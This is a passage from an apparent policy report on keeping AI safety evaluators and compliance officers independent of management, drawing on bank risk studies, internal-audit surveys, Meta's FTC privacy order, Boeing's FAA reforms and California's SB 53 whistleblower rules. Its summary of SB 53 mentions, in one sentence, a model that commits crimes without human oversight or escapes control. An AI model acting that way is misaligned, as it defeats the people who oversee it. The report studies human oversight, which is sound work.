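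With 16 years of data, they could address selection better than Aebi and colleagues could. They compared each group with itself over time, so a culture that never changed could not produce the result. Tail risk was still lower in the year after a group's score rose. But this finding lost statistical significance when they kept the weights of the six components constant over the years, and again when they added the reporting line. A change of culture could also have both improved the score and reduced the risk.

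Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to isolate improvements in risk management that did not come from a group's own choices. Many groups strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after the market crisis and a change in American banking law. They predicted each group's later score from the average improvement among other groups of similar size, and higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. This method works only if changes at similar groups had no other connection with a group's risk. That is questionable, because groups of similar size often face the same supervisors and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli write that it is "very difficult to empirically distinguish" an effect of risk management from a change in a bank's appetite for risk.

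A powerful risk officer and an attentive board committee seem likely to reduce risk somewhat. The separate effect of the officer's reporting line is much less certain.

### Auditors who reported less risk to directors

An experiment avoids the selection problem because the researchers, not the companies, decide who reports to whom. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. They varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the board's audit committee. Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the audit committee than to management. Those who reported to the committee also rated the risk lower than those who reported to management.

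Reporting to the board is supposed to have the opposite effect, but there is a plausible explanation. When an auditor tells a manager that the risk of fraud is high, they can discuss it, and the manager may fix the problem quietly. Telling directors the same thing can sound like an accusation against the managers. The directors may order an investigation, and if it finds nothing, the auditor has lost the trust of both groups and still has to work with the managers every day. An auditor who is unsure may therefore rate the risk as moderate instead of high.

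Directors' reactions can make this worse. Internal Auditor's *When audit committees want to hear no evil from internal audit* cites the fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, which Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, helped uncover in 2002. The audit committee's chair was reluctant even to call a meeting. When he gave in, he told her, "I'm about to blow up this company." Cooper persisted, but a less determined auditor might have responded by describing the next problem more gently.

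The experiment used an invented case, and auditors may behave differently when their jobs are at risk. It also concerned fraud, which implies that somebody is guilty, whereas a model can fail a safety test without anyone having done anything wrong. And it measured only how auditors rated a risk they had been shown, so a line to the board could still be worthwhile if it stops managers from suppressing reports, even if it makes the reports a little milder.

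The result does suggest some ways to design a reporting line for AI safety:

- **Report everything on a schedule.** If the directors receive every test result each month, sending them a bad one is routine and need not look like an attack on a colleague.
- **Rate the risk before choosing the reader.** An evaluator who has already recorded a result as "serious" cannot easily soften it when she learns that it will go to the board.
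- **Agree in advance what a number means.** The evaluator in the pathogen example has a figure of 94 per cent and a minimum of 99, so she has little room to shade the result. She has more room if she must describe how dangerous the failures are.
- **Protect people after a false alarm.** An evaluator who was wrong in good faith needs protection at least as much as one who was right.

Private meetings with directors should help too, but probably only if they happen often enough for evaluators and directors to know each other. An evaluator who first meets the committee to deliver bad news is in much the same position as the auditors in the experiment.

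### How often executives ask for a different finding

The case for a line to the board depends partly on how common management pressure is. Larry Rittenberg, a professor emeritus at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte & Touche, surveyed heads of internal audit in North America for the IIA's research foundation. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) puts the number who took part at 494. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

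- 54.7 per cent had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding.
- 49 per cent had been told not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5 per cent had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

The second figure is perhaps the most worrying for a board, because directors may not notice a missing report. Auditors faced pressure ranging from cuts in staff and budget to threats of dismissal or even violence.

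In slides about the research, Miller defines political pressure as an attempt by leaders to manipulate an audit for personal benefit or "to protect an organization". The second motive may be more common at an AI company. An executive who believes that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead can ask for a softer report and believe that doing so is right.

These figures do not show what share of audits executives interfere with, because "at least once" may cover a career of several decades. They also do not show how many heads of audit changed their findings, only how many were told to. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

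The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure*, based on a larger survey from the same year with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, gives a lower figure. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that 23 per cent had been told to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid. Another 11 per cent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who also wrote this report, adds the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34 per cent. That is probably too high, since people may decline to answer for other reasons, but 23 per cent is probably too low.

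Part of the gap between the surveys must come from who answered them. Only about a quarter of the respondents to the global survey were heads of audit, and 44 per cent were ordinary staff, who are less likely to receive such an order directly. The person who reports findings to the board seems to face the most pressure, which is a reason to protect that person most strongly.

We can't tell from either figure whether a line to the board reduces the pressure. But professional standards had long recommended such a line by 2015, and many of these heads of audit presumably had one. If so, executives still asked them for a different finding, although the line may have made it easier to refuse.

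### What carries over to AI companies led by their founders

Of these findings, the 24-point advantage at Aebi's seven banks probably applies least well to AI companies, because the sample is small and covers one crisis in a heavily regulated industry. It also measures losses to shareholders. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company, so a board that served its shareholders well could still accept too much risk. OpenAI partly addresses this, since its directors may consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions.

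A reporting line to the board also does less to protect a safety officer's independence when a founder controls the board. Most bank boards could probably have dismissed their chief executive, although the chief executive also chaired the board at 76 per cent of the 55 banks for which Aebi and colleagues had this information. A safety officer who reported to Meta's board would be reporting to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. At such a company, it would help more if someone outside the founder's control appointed the directors who receive the reports.

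The findings about a risk officer's authority probably carry over to AI companies. In any industry, an officer with high rank and good pay can get into the meetings where executives make decisions and is harder to ignore. But authority doesn't make an officer independent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would score well for rank on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, and his shares and research job would not lower his score.

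Frequent committee meetings are the cheapest measure with some support from both bank studies. They should matter at least as much at AI companies as at banks, because an AI company may release several models a year.

The discomfort that auditors felt in the experiment could be stronger at a young company. Teams are small, so everyone knows who ran a test, and the founders may sit on the board that receives the result. But good AI researchers can easily find another job, so they should be less afraid of losing their current one. It is hard to say which matters more.

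Both bank studies also suggest that boards will undervalue a strong risk officer when there is no crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that groups with higher scores had better share returns during the crisis but not in normal years, and Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce returns in good times. Directors of an AI company will likewise see each delay that a safety officer causes, but not the accidents she prevents. They should therefore set her pay, budget and powers before a disagreement over a particular launch arises.

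AI companies could test fairly cheaply whether their reporting lines change what people report. A company could give its evaluators the same invented test results and ask them each to write a summary and rate the danger. Half, chosen at random, would write for the head of product and the rest for the board's safety committee. If the ratings differed, the directors would know which way to correct the reports they receive. One company may have too few evaluators for a clear answer, but several could run the same experiment and pool the results without revealing anything about their models.

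## Did independence ordered by regulators hold up against management?

The banks in those studies chose their own reporting lines, but regulators sometimes impose them. Meta had to create an independent privacy committee after the US government accused it of misleading users. Boeing employees who approve aircraft designs on the government's behalf must do so independently of the company. Outside reviewers later found much of the required structure in place at both companies, but some of the people it was meant to protect still depended on ordinary managers.

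### What Meta had to set up

Facebook (now Meta) settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012. The FTC later accused it of breaking that settlement, partly by letting app developers collect data that users had tried to restrict. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and change how it supervised privacy. A court approved the deal in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets out the terms, which last for 20 years.

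The order requires a privacy committee of independent directors that meets at least four times a year. The board cannot appoint or remove a member unless a second committee of independent directors recommends it. Shareholders can remove a member for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the votes, which is more than Mark Zuckerberg controls (FTC, 2019). This restricts a founder who could otherwise replace any director. But it applies only to removals for that reason, and Zuckerberg could give a different one. The GDPR's protection of data protection officers has the same weakness.

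The privacy committee must approve the company's choice of compliance officers, and the company cannot remove one unless a majority of the committee agrees. The FTC stressed in its announcement that neither the chief executive nor other employees could remove an officer. The order has no rule on the officers' pay or whom they report to.

An outside assessor examines the privacy program, first after six months and then every two years. Meta selects the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must both approve, and the committee must also consent to any removal. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management. After each full assessment, that private session must cover any problems the assessor has had with management. This requirement is better than the general advice to hold private sessions, because the assessor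 does not have to decide whether to raise an awkward subject. The main gap is that Meta can withhold documents from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify separately, every quarter, that the program complies with the order. A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties. However, the order allows Zuckerberg to base his certification only on his own knowledge, written confirmations from staff, summaries of privacy reviews and important issues from incident reports. Staff prepare almost all of this. The threat of penalties is therefore useful against a chief executive who knows about a problem, but it does less to stop managers from softening bad news before he sees it.

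The same summaries and the detailed reviews behind them go to the assessor. The order does not require the compliance officers to send them to the privacy committee, which gets a quarterly briefing from management. The directors can still question the assessor, who must receive the detailed reviews at least 21 days before their meeting.

The committee has no stated power to stop a product. Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and record the decision, but the order does not specify who makes that decision.

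### What the assessor found

Facebook appointed three directors to the committee in May 2020 and hired the consulting firm Protiviti as assessor. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021.

The directors seem to have been active. In its letter sending the report to the FTC, Facebook (2021) counted nine committee meetings since May 2020, or about eight a year. That is twice the required number and slightly above the frequency at which Aebi and colleagues found that having a risk committee was associated with better returns for banks. The directors met Protiviti four times during the six months. Facebook also wrote that Protiviti described its access to employees, documents and information as extensive.

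The compliance officer's position was weaker. The order requires one of the compliance officers to be the chief privacy officer for product. Michel Protti held both roles, so he ran much of the program whose compliance he certified. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, reported that Protti answered to the chief technology officer, who answered to Zuckerberg. Management could not remove him on its own, but he was two levels below the chief executive.

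Facebook's *Privacy Committee Charter* (2020) helps a little, because it makes the committee responsible for overseeing the selection and performance of the compliance officers. Directors who judge an officer's performance can at least contradict a manager's hostile appraisal. But the order would have protected Protti better if it had let the directors set his pay.

Protiviti addressed its report to Protti and copied in the privacy committee, so he could not keep the findings from the directors. But he wrote the covering letter to the regulator, in which he called the order a "watershed moment" and described the program's progress at length.

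Protiviti concluded that the main elements of an effective program were in place, but that some were much less developed than others and that "substantial additional work" was necessary. One of its three general observations concerned independence, and in response Facebook promised to strengthen its privacy unit so that it "operates as an independent compliance function". The wording suggests that the unit was not yet operating that way eight months after the program began.

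Outsiders cannot tell how serious the other weaknesses were because the assessment was redacted. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes passages in which even the subject of the evaluation is blacked out. Swift explains that, after a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the FTC had to accept Facebook's view of what was confidential unless it could show that the company did not treat the material as confidential.

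Even so, this is fairly good evidence that an outside assessor can criticise the company that pays it. Protiviti knew that the directors and two government departments would read the report, which made it harder for managers to negotiate the criticism away. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) wrote that the FTC's agreement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's privacy work. He was describing his own program, so the assessor's less flattering account deserves more weight.

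### The FTC's accusations and Meta's answer

In May 2023 the FTC moved to tighten the settlement. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* draws on Protiviti's report to allege that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy program. It describes the number of gaps and the severity of the worst ones as a substantial risk to the public.

It also alleges two older failures:

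- Meta had promised to cut off apps that a user had not opened for 90 days, but some continued to receive the user's data until June 2020.
- Coding errors let children on the Messenger Kids app talk to people their parents had not approved. Meta fixed the last of these errors in July 2019.

Neither failure is much evidence about the new safeguards, because the Messenger Kids errors ended before the order took effect and the data sharing ended about two months afterward.

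The FTC proposed barring Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a law firm's critique, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

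The objection has some merit. Meta pays the assessor, and under this rule one sentence about a weakness in the program could delay every product from Instagram to virtual-reality headsets. The assessor would be under great pressure to leave that sentence out, and could report the weakness more freely if the rule blocked only the affected products. An AI company that wants an outside evaluator to approve its releases would also have to choose between blocking all of them and blocking only those affected.

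Meta rejected the accusations, which its spokesman Andy Stone called a "political stunt" (JD Supra, 2023). The company said it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading program (Insurance Journal, 2023). In its formal answer, Meta (2024) argued that it had complied with the order, that a program can have gaps without being ineffective, and that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement without the company's consent. American Action Forum, a policy group, criticised the FTC for relying on a 2021 report that was only the first in a series.

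Meta seems right that gaps alone do not prove failure, since the FTC's order requires the assessor to look for them. If regulators treat every reported gap as a violation, companies will look for assessors who report fewer. But a company could use Meta's argument to excuse almost any weakness, and the redactions prevent the public from judging whether these gaps were minor.

FTC staff answered Meta's legal arguments in *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues* (June 2024). It is unclear whether the Commission has since ruled on the proposed changes, so the accusation that Meta's program was ineffective remains an allegation.

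### Handing the reviews to software

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of product risks, including privacy risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems.

The FTC's order requires a review before launch but does not expressly require a person to do it, so automated review may comply. Managers also cannot pressure software by threatening to withhold a bonus, and software might apply the rules more consistently than a tired reviewer.

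The questionnaire is the weakness because if product staff describe a risky change as routine, the software may approve it without any independent reviewer seeing it. This would be like letting the product head in the pathogen example report the refusal rate himself. The privacy committee could guard against this by having the assessor repeat a random sample of the automated reviews from the original technical records.

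### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Although Boeing employs and pays them, they are legally distinct from the company while doing this work and must act independently of it. FAA rules also require Boeing to make sure that nobody interferes with the work and that the employees' other duties do not conflict with it.

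An internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a US House committee later published, showed how difficult it could be to stay independent of management. Of the approvers who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the first in 2018, later killed 346 people.

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company moved all its engineers under the chief engineer instead of the heads of its businesses. In 2021 it separated the approvers' management from the design engineers and business units, and put that management under a new chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer. A year later it added an ombudsperson to advise approvers who had concerns. The FAA required Boeing to protect the approvers' independence, but Boeing designed most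 of these changes itself.

Congress had meanwhile ordered an outside review, and its results appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews, including one with a member of Boeing's board. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful about criticising the company.

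### Where retaliation remained possible

The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and "furlough ranking", the order in which employees lose work when the company cuts back.

The AI evaluator with a secondary line to the board had the same problem. At Boeing, an approver's company supervisor had authority over the approver's pay and career path and took part in the yearly audit of the approver's work for the FAA. The panel warned that this could erode the approver's independence and recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the approval unit from those audits.

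Some approvers also reported less formal consequences after raising concerns, such as changes in their leaders' behaviour or new assignments they had not asked for. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees did not receive a raise they had expected. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. An employee would find it hard to prove that consequences like these were retaliation.

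The change in reporting line was also incomplete. Despite what the panel called the "on paper" change, some engineers who approve designs still answered to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed still referred to the old structure, and none explained how work was done under the new one. A director who saw only the organisation chart would have thought that these engineers were independent of their former managers.

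When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its reforms were working, the company provided none, and the panel concluded that it was not actively monitoring the reforms. An annual survey of who had appraised each approver would have exposed the problem quickly.

Executives had only a modest financial reason to correct it. The board had included product safety in the bonus formula, but it made up about 4 per cent of the annual award for 2022, so an executive could miss the safety measure completely and lose little.

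Boeing applied some of the pressure through the regulator. FAA employees told the panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the approvers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Protecting the approvers from Boeing's managers would not have helped in these cases, because Boeing could take the argument to someone more senior at the FAA. A frontier developer's chief executive could do much the same by persuading the board's chair before the safety committee meets.

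### After the panel's report

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and agreed to track each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Most were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA alone, and two to both.

A year later, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, the last months of the panel's work. It alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the approval unit had pressed an approver to sign off on a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The approver had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

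This is more direct evidence than the interviews because it concerns a particular decision about a particular aircraft. It is encouraging that the approver had recorded an unwelcome judgement and that the regulator found out about the pressure. The size of the fine is less encouraging, because a large airliner costs tens of millions of dollars and $3.1 million would not greatly trouble a company that was late with its deliveries.

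Later the same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Alternating is a sensible way to return authority gradually, because the FAA can compare the problems it finds in its weeks with those Boeing's staff report in theirs. AI companies could do something similar by having an outside evaluator, instead of their own staff, run the full safety tests on every second model.

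### Yearly audits of European platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they meet their duties under the Act, including the Article 41 requirement for an independent compliance function. The auditor gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond, and must justify any decision not to follow a recommendation. It must also publish the audit report.

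The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are more specific about conflicts of interest than Meta's order. But the platform chooses the auditor without needing a regulator's approval, whereas the FTC had to approve Protiviti.

A positive opinion on Article 41 would provide less assurance than it appears to, because the article contains no rule on pay. An auditor who relied only on the organisation chart could also miss a problem like Boeing's, where staff had new supervisors but still answered to the old ones.

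### Flaws in the rules and failures to follow them

At Meta, most of the known weaknesses are in the order itself. Boeing had both kinds of problem.

| Protection | Weakness in the written arrangement | Known or alleged failure in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's privacy committee | No stated power to stop a product | None known |
| Meta's compliance officer | No rule on pay or reporting line; may also run the program | In 2021 the privacy unit was not yet fully independent |
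| The chief executive's certification | May rest on summaries from staff | None known |
| Meta's outside assessor | Meta can withhold privileged documents | None known |
| New reporting line for Boeing's approvers | Company supervisors kept influence over pay and appraisal | Some approvers still answered to their old supervisors |
| Ban on interfering with Boeing's approvers | None obvious | The FAA alleges pressure to sign off an aircraft |

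For Meta, "none known" is weak evidence because much of the record is confidential. The protections against removal may also never have been seriously tested. There is no public evidence that Zuckerberg tried and failed to remove a committee member, a compliance officer or the assessor. The rules may have deterred him, or he may never have wanted to remove anyone.

The flaws in the rules are easier to fix. The FTC could have added one sentence to its order requiring the privacy committee to set the compliance officer's pay, and Boeing could end supervisors' role in the approvers' appraisals. A company that copies either model for AI safety should make both changes before anyone has a reason to object.

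Failures in practice are harder to address because somebody has to notice them first. Boeing's documents forbade interference, and its organisation chart showed the approvers under new management. The panel learned what was happening by asking the approvers. Directors of an AI company could easily do the same by asking each safety evaluator, in private, who decided their last raise and who could change their next assignment. If the answer is the head of product, the reporting line to the board does not yet protect them.

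## How do employees' safety concerns reach the board, and what happens to those who raise them?

Private interviews with evaluators help only if directors arrange them, so employees with safety concerns also need a way to reach the board without being asked. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to accept anonymous reports of safety problems from some of their staff and share those reports with directors.

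A security chief at Twitter, a security manager at WhatsApp and a researcher at OpenAI each say that their employer dismissed them after they took concerns to the top of the company. All three companies deny that the concerns were the reason.

### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 is best known for requiring published safety frameworks, but the California Legislature also used it to add a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. Each large frontier developer must give certain employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The employee needs a good-faith belief in one of two things:

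- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken SB 53's rules for developers, for example by not following its own published framework.

The second ground will usually be easier to use. A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

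The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

Giving directors the reports themselves is better than giving them a count, because they can judge whether the company responded adequately. But executives receive the reports too, and the law does not require directors to discuss them without executives present. It also does not specify who prepares the reports for the directors. If that person works for the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive reaches the board only if a subordinate is willing to risk passing it on.

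The evaluator in the pathogen example could use this channel because her job is to test models for such dangers. If the 99 per cent rule is in the company's published framework, Friday's release would break the law. She could report this on Tuesday, but the directors might not read her report until the end of the quarter. If the product head is an officer, he could also receive a copy, unless she had accused him of wrongdoing. An employee who describes a problem without blaming anyone may therefore get less protection than one who names the person responsible.

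Many of her colleagues could not use the channel, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on an ordinary product may not qualify. The California Legislature also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the governor had convened, had noted that most existing protections apply to all employees, though it accepted that covering contractors and other outsiders would cost companies more.

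### The ban on retaliation

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of every size. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a reasonable concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

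The list does not mention directors. A director probably counts as a person with authority over the employee, but a company's lawyer could argue that only the board as a whole has that authority. The legislature could have removed the doubt by adding "or a director".

An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps with a problem data protection officers face in Europe, where an employer can cite a restructuring to justify the punishment. A court can also suspend the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence.

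The requirement to provide an anonymous channel is harder to enforce, because SB 53 sets no civil penalty for violating it. An employee might be able to sue over a missing channel, but would probably have to give up anonymity to do it.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, including staff outside the covered group. Firm commitments in a developer's framework are therefore important, because an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule has less legal protection.

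### OpenAI's two tracks

According to its website, OpenAI opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. That October, it became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is much longer than the 2024 policy and applies to all personnel, including contractors. It treats AI safety concerns quite differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment.

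| | SB 53's anonymous channel | OpenAI: AI safety concern | OpenAI: misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents | All personnel | All personnel |
| What follows | An investigation, with monthly updates | A review that is not a formal investigation | An investigation, if the allegation is credible |
| When the reporter hears back | Every month | When the review ends | Usually within 2 business days, then within 30 days |
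| Who else may hear | Officers and directors, every quarter | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" | The audit committee, if the matter is serious |
| If a senior leader is accused | That person need not receive the report | No separate rule | Compliance checks for conflicts of interest first |

The choice of track matters because the same event can fit both. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern, but it lists an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The evaluator may not know whether the product head means to break the rules. She gets an investigation and an answer within about a month if she reports that he is breaking them deliberately, but a review with no deadline if she reports that a release would break them.

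OpenAI's argument for the gentler track is reasonable, since researchers disagree about test results all the time and a formal investigation of each disagreement would make people more guarded. But the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his delegate has the final say on a release. If he has read the 94 per cent result and wants to launch, the team could conclude that the process is working and close the matter, even though this is the disagreement directors most need to hear about.

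In November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a board member or board committee, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not list directors among the people staff can take a concern to. Staff may still be able to write to a director, but a nervous employee will want to see that option in the policy. Adding a contact address for the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would solve this.

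AIWI, a whistleblowers' organisation, calls OpenAI's expanded policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). It welcomes putting the compliance team in charge of the channel, because it had criticised the legal team's large role under the old policy. But it found no promise of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, all of which SB 53 addresses. It also found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of this in practice.

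The policy's definition of retaliation is broad enough to include isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The policy needs some such exception, because otherwise a complaint would shield an employee from any criticism. But poor performance is also the explanation an employer accused of retaliation is most likely to give. Twitter and Meta both said they had dismissed their security whistleblowers for poor performance.

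### Other developers' channels

Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its board gets a quarterly update on every report. xAI promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, but noted that it offered few details. When AIWI published its assessment in January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its public code of conduct and several internal policies cover whistleblowing.

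The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company. An evaluator at Meta would notice how the company treated her, even though her book was not about AI safety.

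### Do staff know and trust these channels?

There is little good evidence on this. AIWI's *Call on AI companies* (2025) reports that many of the current and former employees it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Boeing's approvers described much the same fear. But people who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' organisation may be unusually worried, so the interviews cannot show what share of AI staff feel this way.

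AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, for staff at six developers. It covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. The survey was still open in mid-2026, and AIWI had not published results. AIWI may struggle to get a representative sample because it has to reach employees without their employers' help. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had already sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

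AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones. Most employees report to their own company first, including about three-quarters of those who later won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. They would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

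If lawyers tell evaluators to go to the attorney general first, directors may learn about a dangerous model from an investigator. A board committee could find out how staff see this through the anonymous surveys that the European Code of Practice suggests.

### Why more reports can be good news

Directors who are told each quarter how many reports employees have made must decide what the number means, and an executive may present a fall as progress. The best evidence on this comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which covers more than a million reports from employees of listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which Anthropic also uses for anonymous reports.

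Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version of the study in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, reporting that a typical increase in use (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

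The result makes sense if the number of reports depends more on trust than on misconduct. Every large company has problems, and staff who expect someone to listen report them while they are still small, so managers can fix them before they lead to lawsuits. If staff expect to be ignored or punished, the problems continue unnoticed.

As with the bank studies, selection could explain the result, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The figures also may not apply to warnings about a model, because most reports to such systems concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or disputes with a manager. Still, companies with more reports did not end up in court more often, as we would expect if more reports mainly reflected more wrongdoing.

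A board committee should therefore be concerned if it receives no safety reports. Suppose two AI developers each employ 300 people who test models, and in a year one passes 25 safety reports to its directors while the other passes none. The second may have excellent safety practices, but its directors could check whether internal audit finds problems that nobody reported. If auditors find serious problems that several employees already knew about, employees probably don't trust the reporting channel. Rewarding executives for lowering the number of reports would also be a mistake, since the easiest way to do so is to discourage employees from reporting.

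### Twitter: a security chief in the boardroom

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. The company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice, and the press published his allegations in August.

Zatko alleged that Twitter executives told him to brief the board orally on his first findings instead of giving it a detailed written report, told him to present selected and misleading data that suggested progress, and had an outside consultant's report edited without his knowledge. By his account, the board's risk committee received misleading material in December 2021, he raised his objections with the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and Twitter dismissed him while he was preparing a written correction.

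Twitter replied that it had dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his complaint was a false narrative full of inconsistencies. No regulator has publicly confirmed his claims about the board. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter had agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over lost pay, which does not prove either side right. The settlement reportedly barred him from criticising Twitter in public but allowed him to complain to the government, which he did within weeks.

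Zatko briefed directors in person, which is better access than almost any AI evaluator has today. If his account is true, this access did not help, because other executives controlled what he presented. A private session could have made a difference if a director had asked him whether the slides were accurate. So could a rule that the head of security's written report goes to the committee unedited, with management's comments attached separately.

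Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, dissolved the board and became the company's only director and its chief executive. Two weeks later the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. Twitter was under an FTC order on privacy and security. *The Verge* published an internal message in which a company lawyer warned that engineers might have to certify their own compliance with the order. The FTC said it was following events "with deep concern". Musk told staff that Twitter would do whatever it took to comply.

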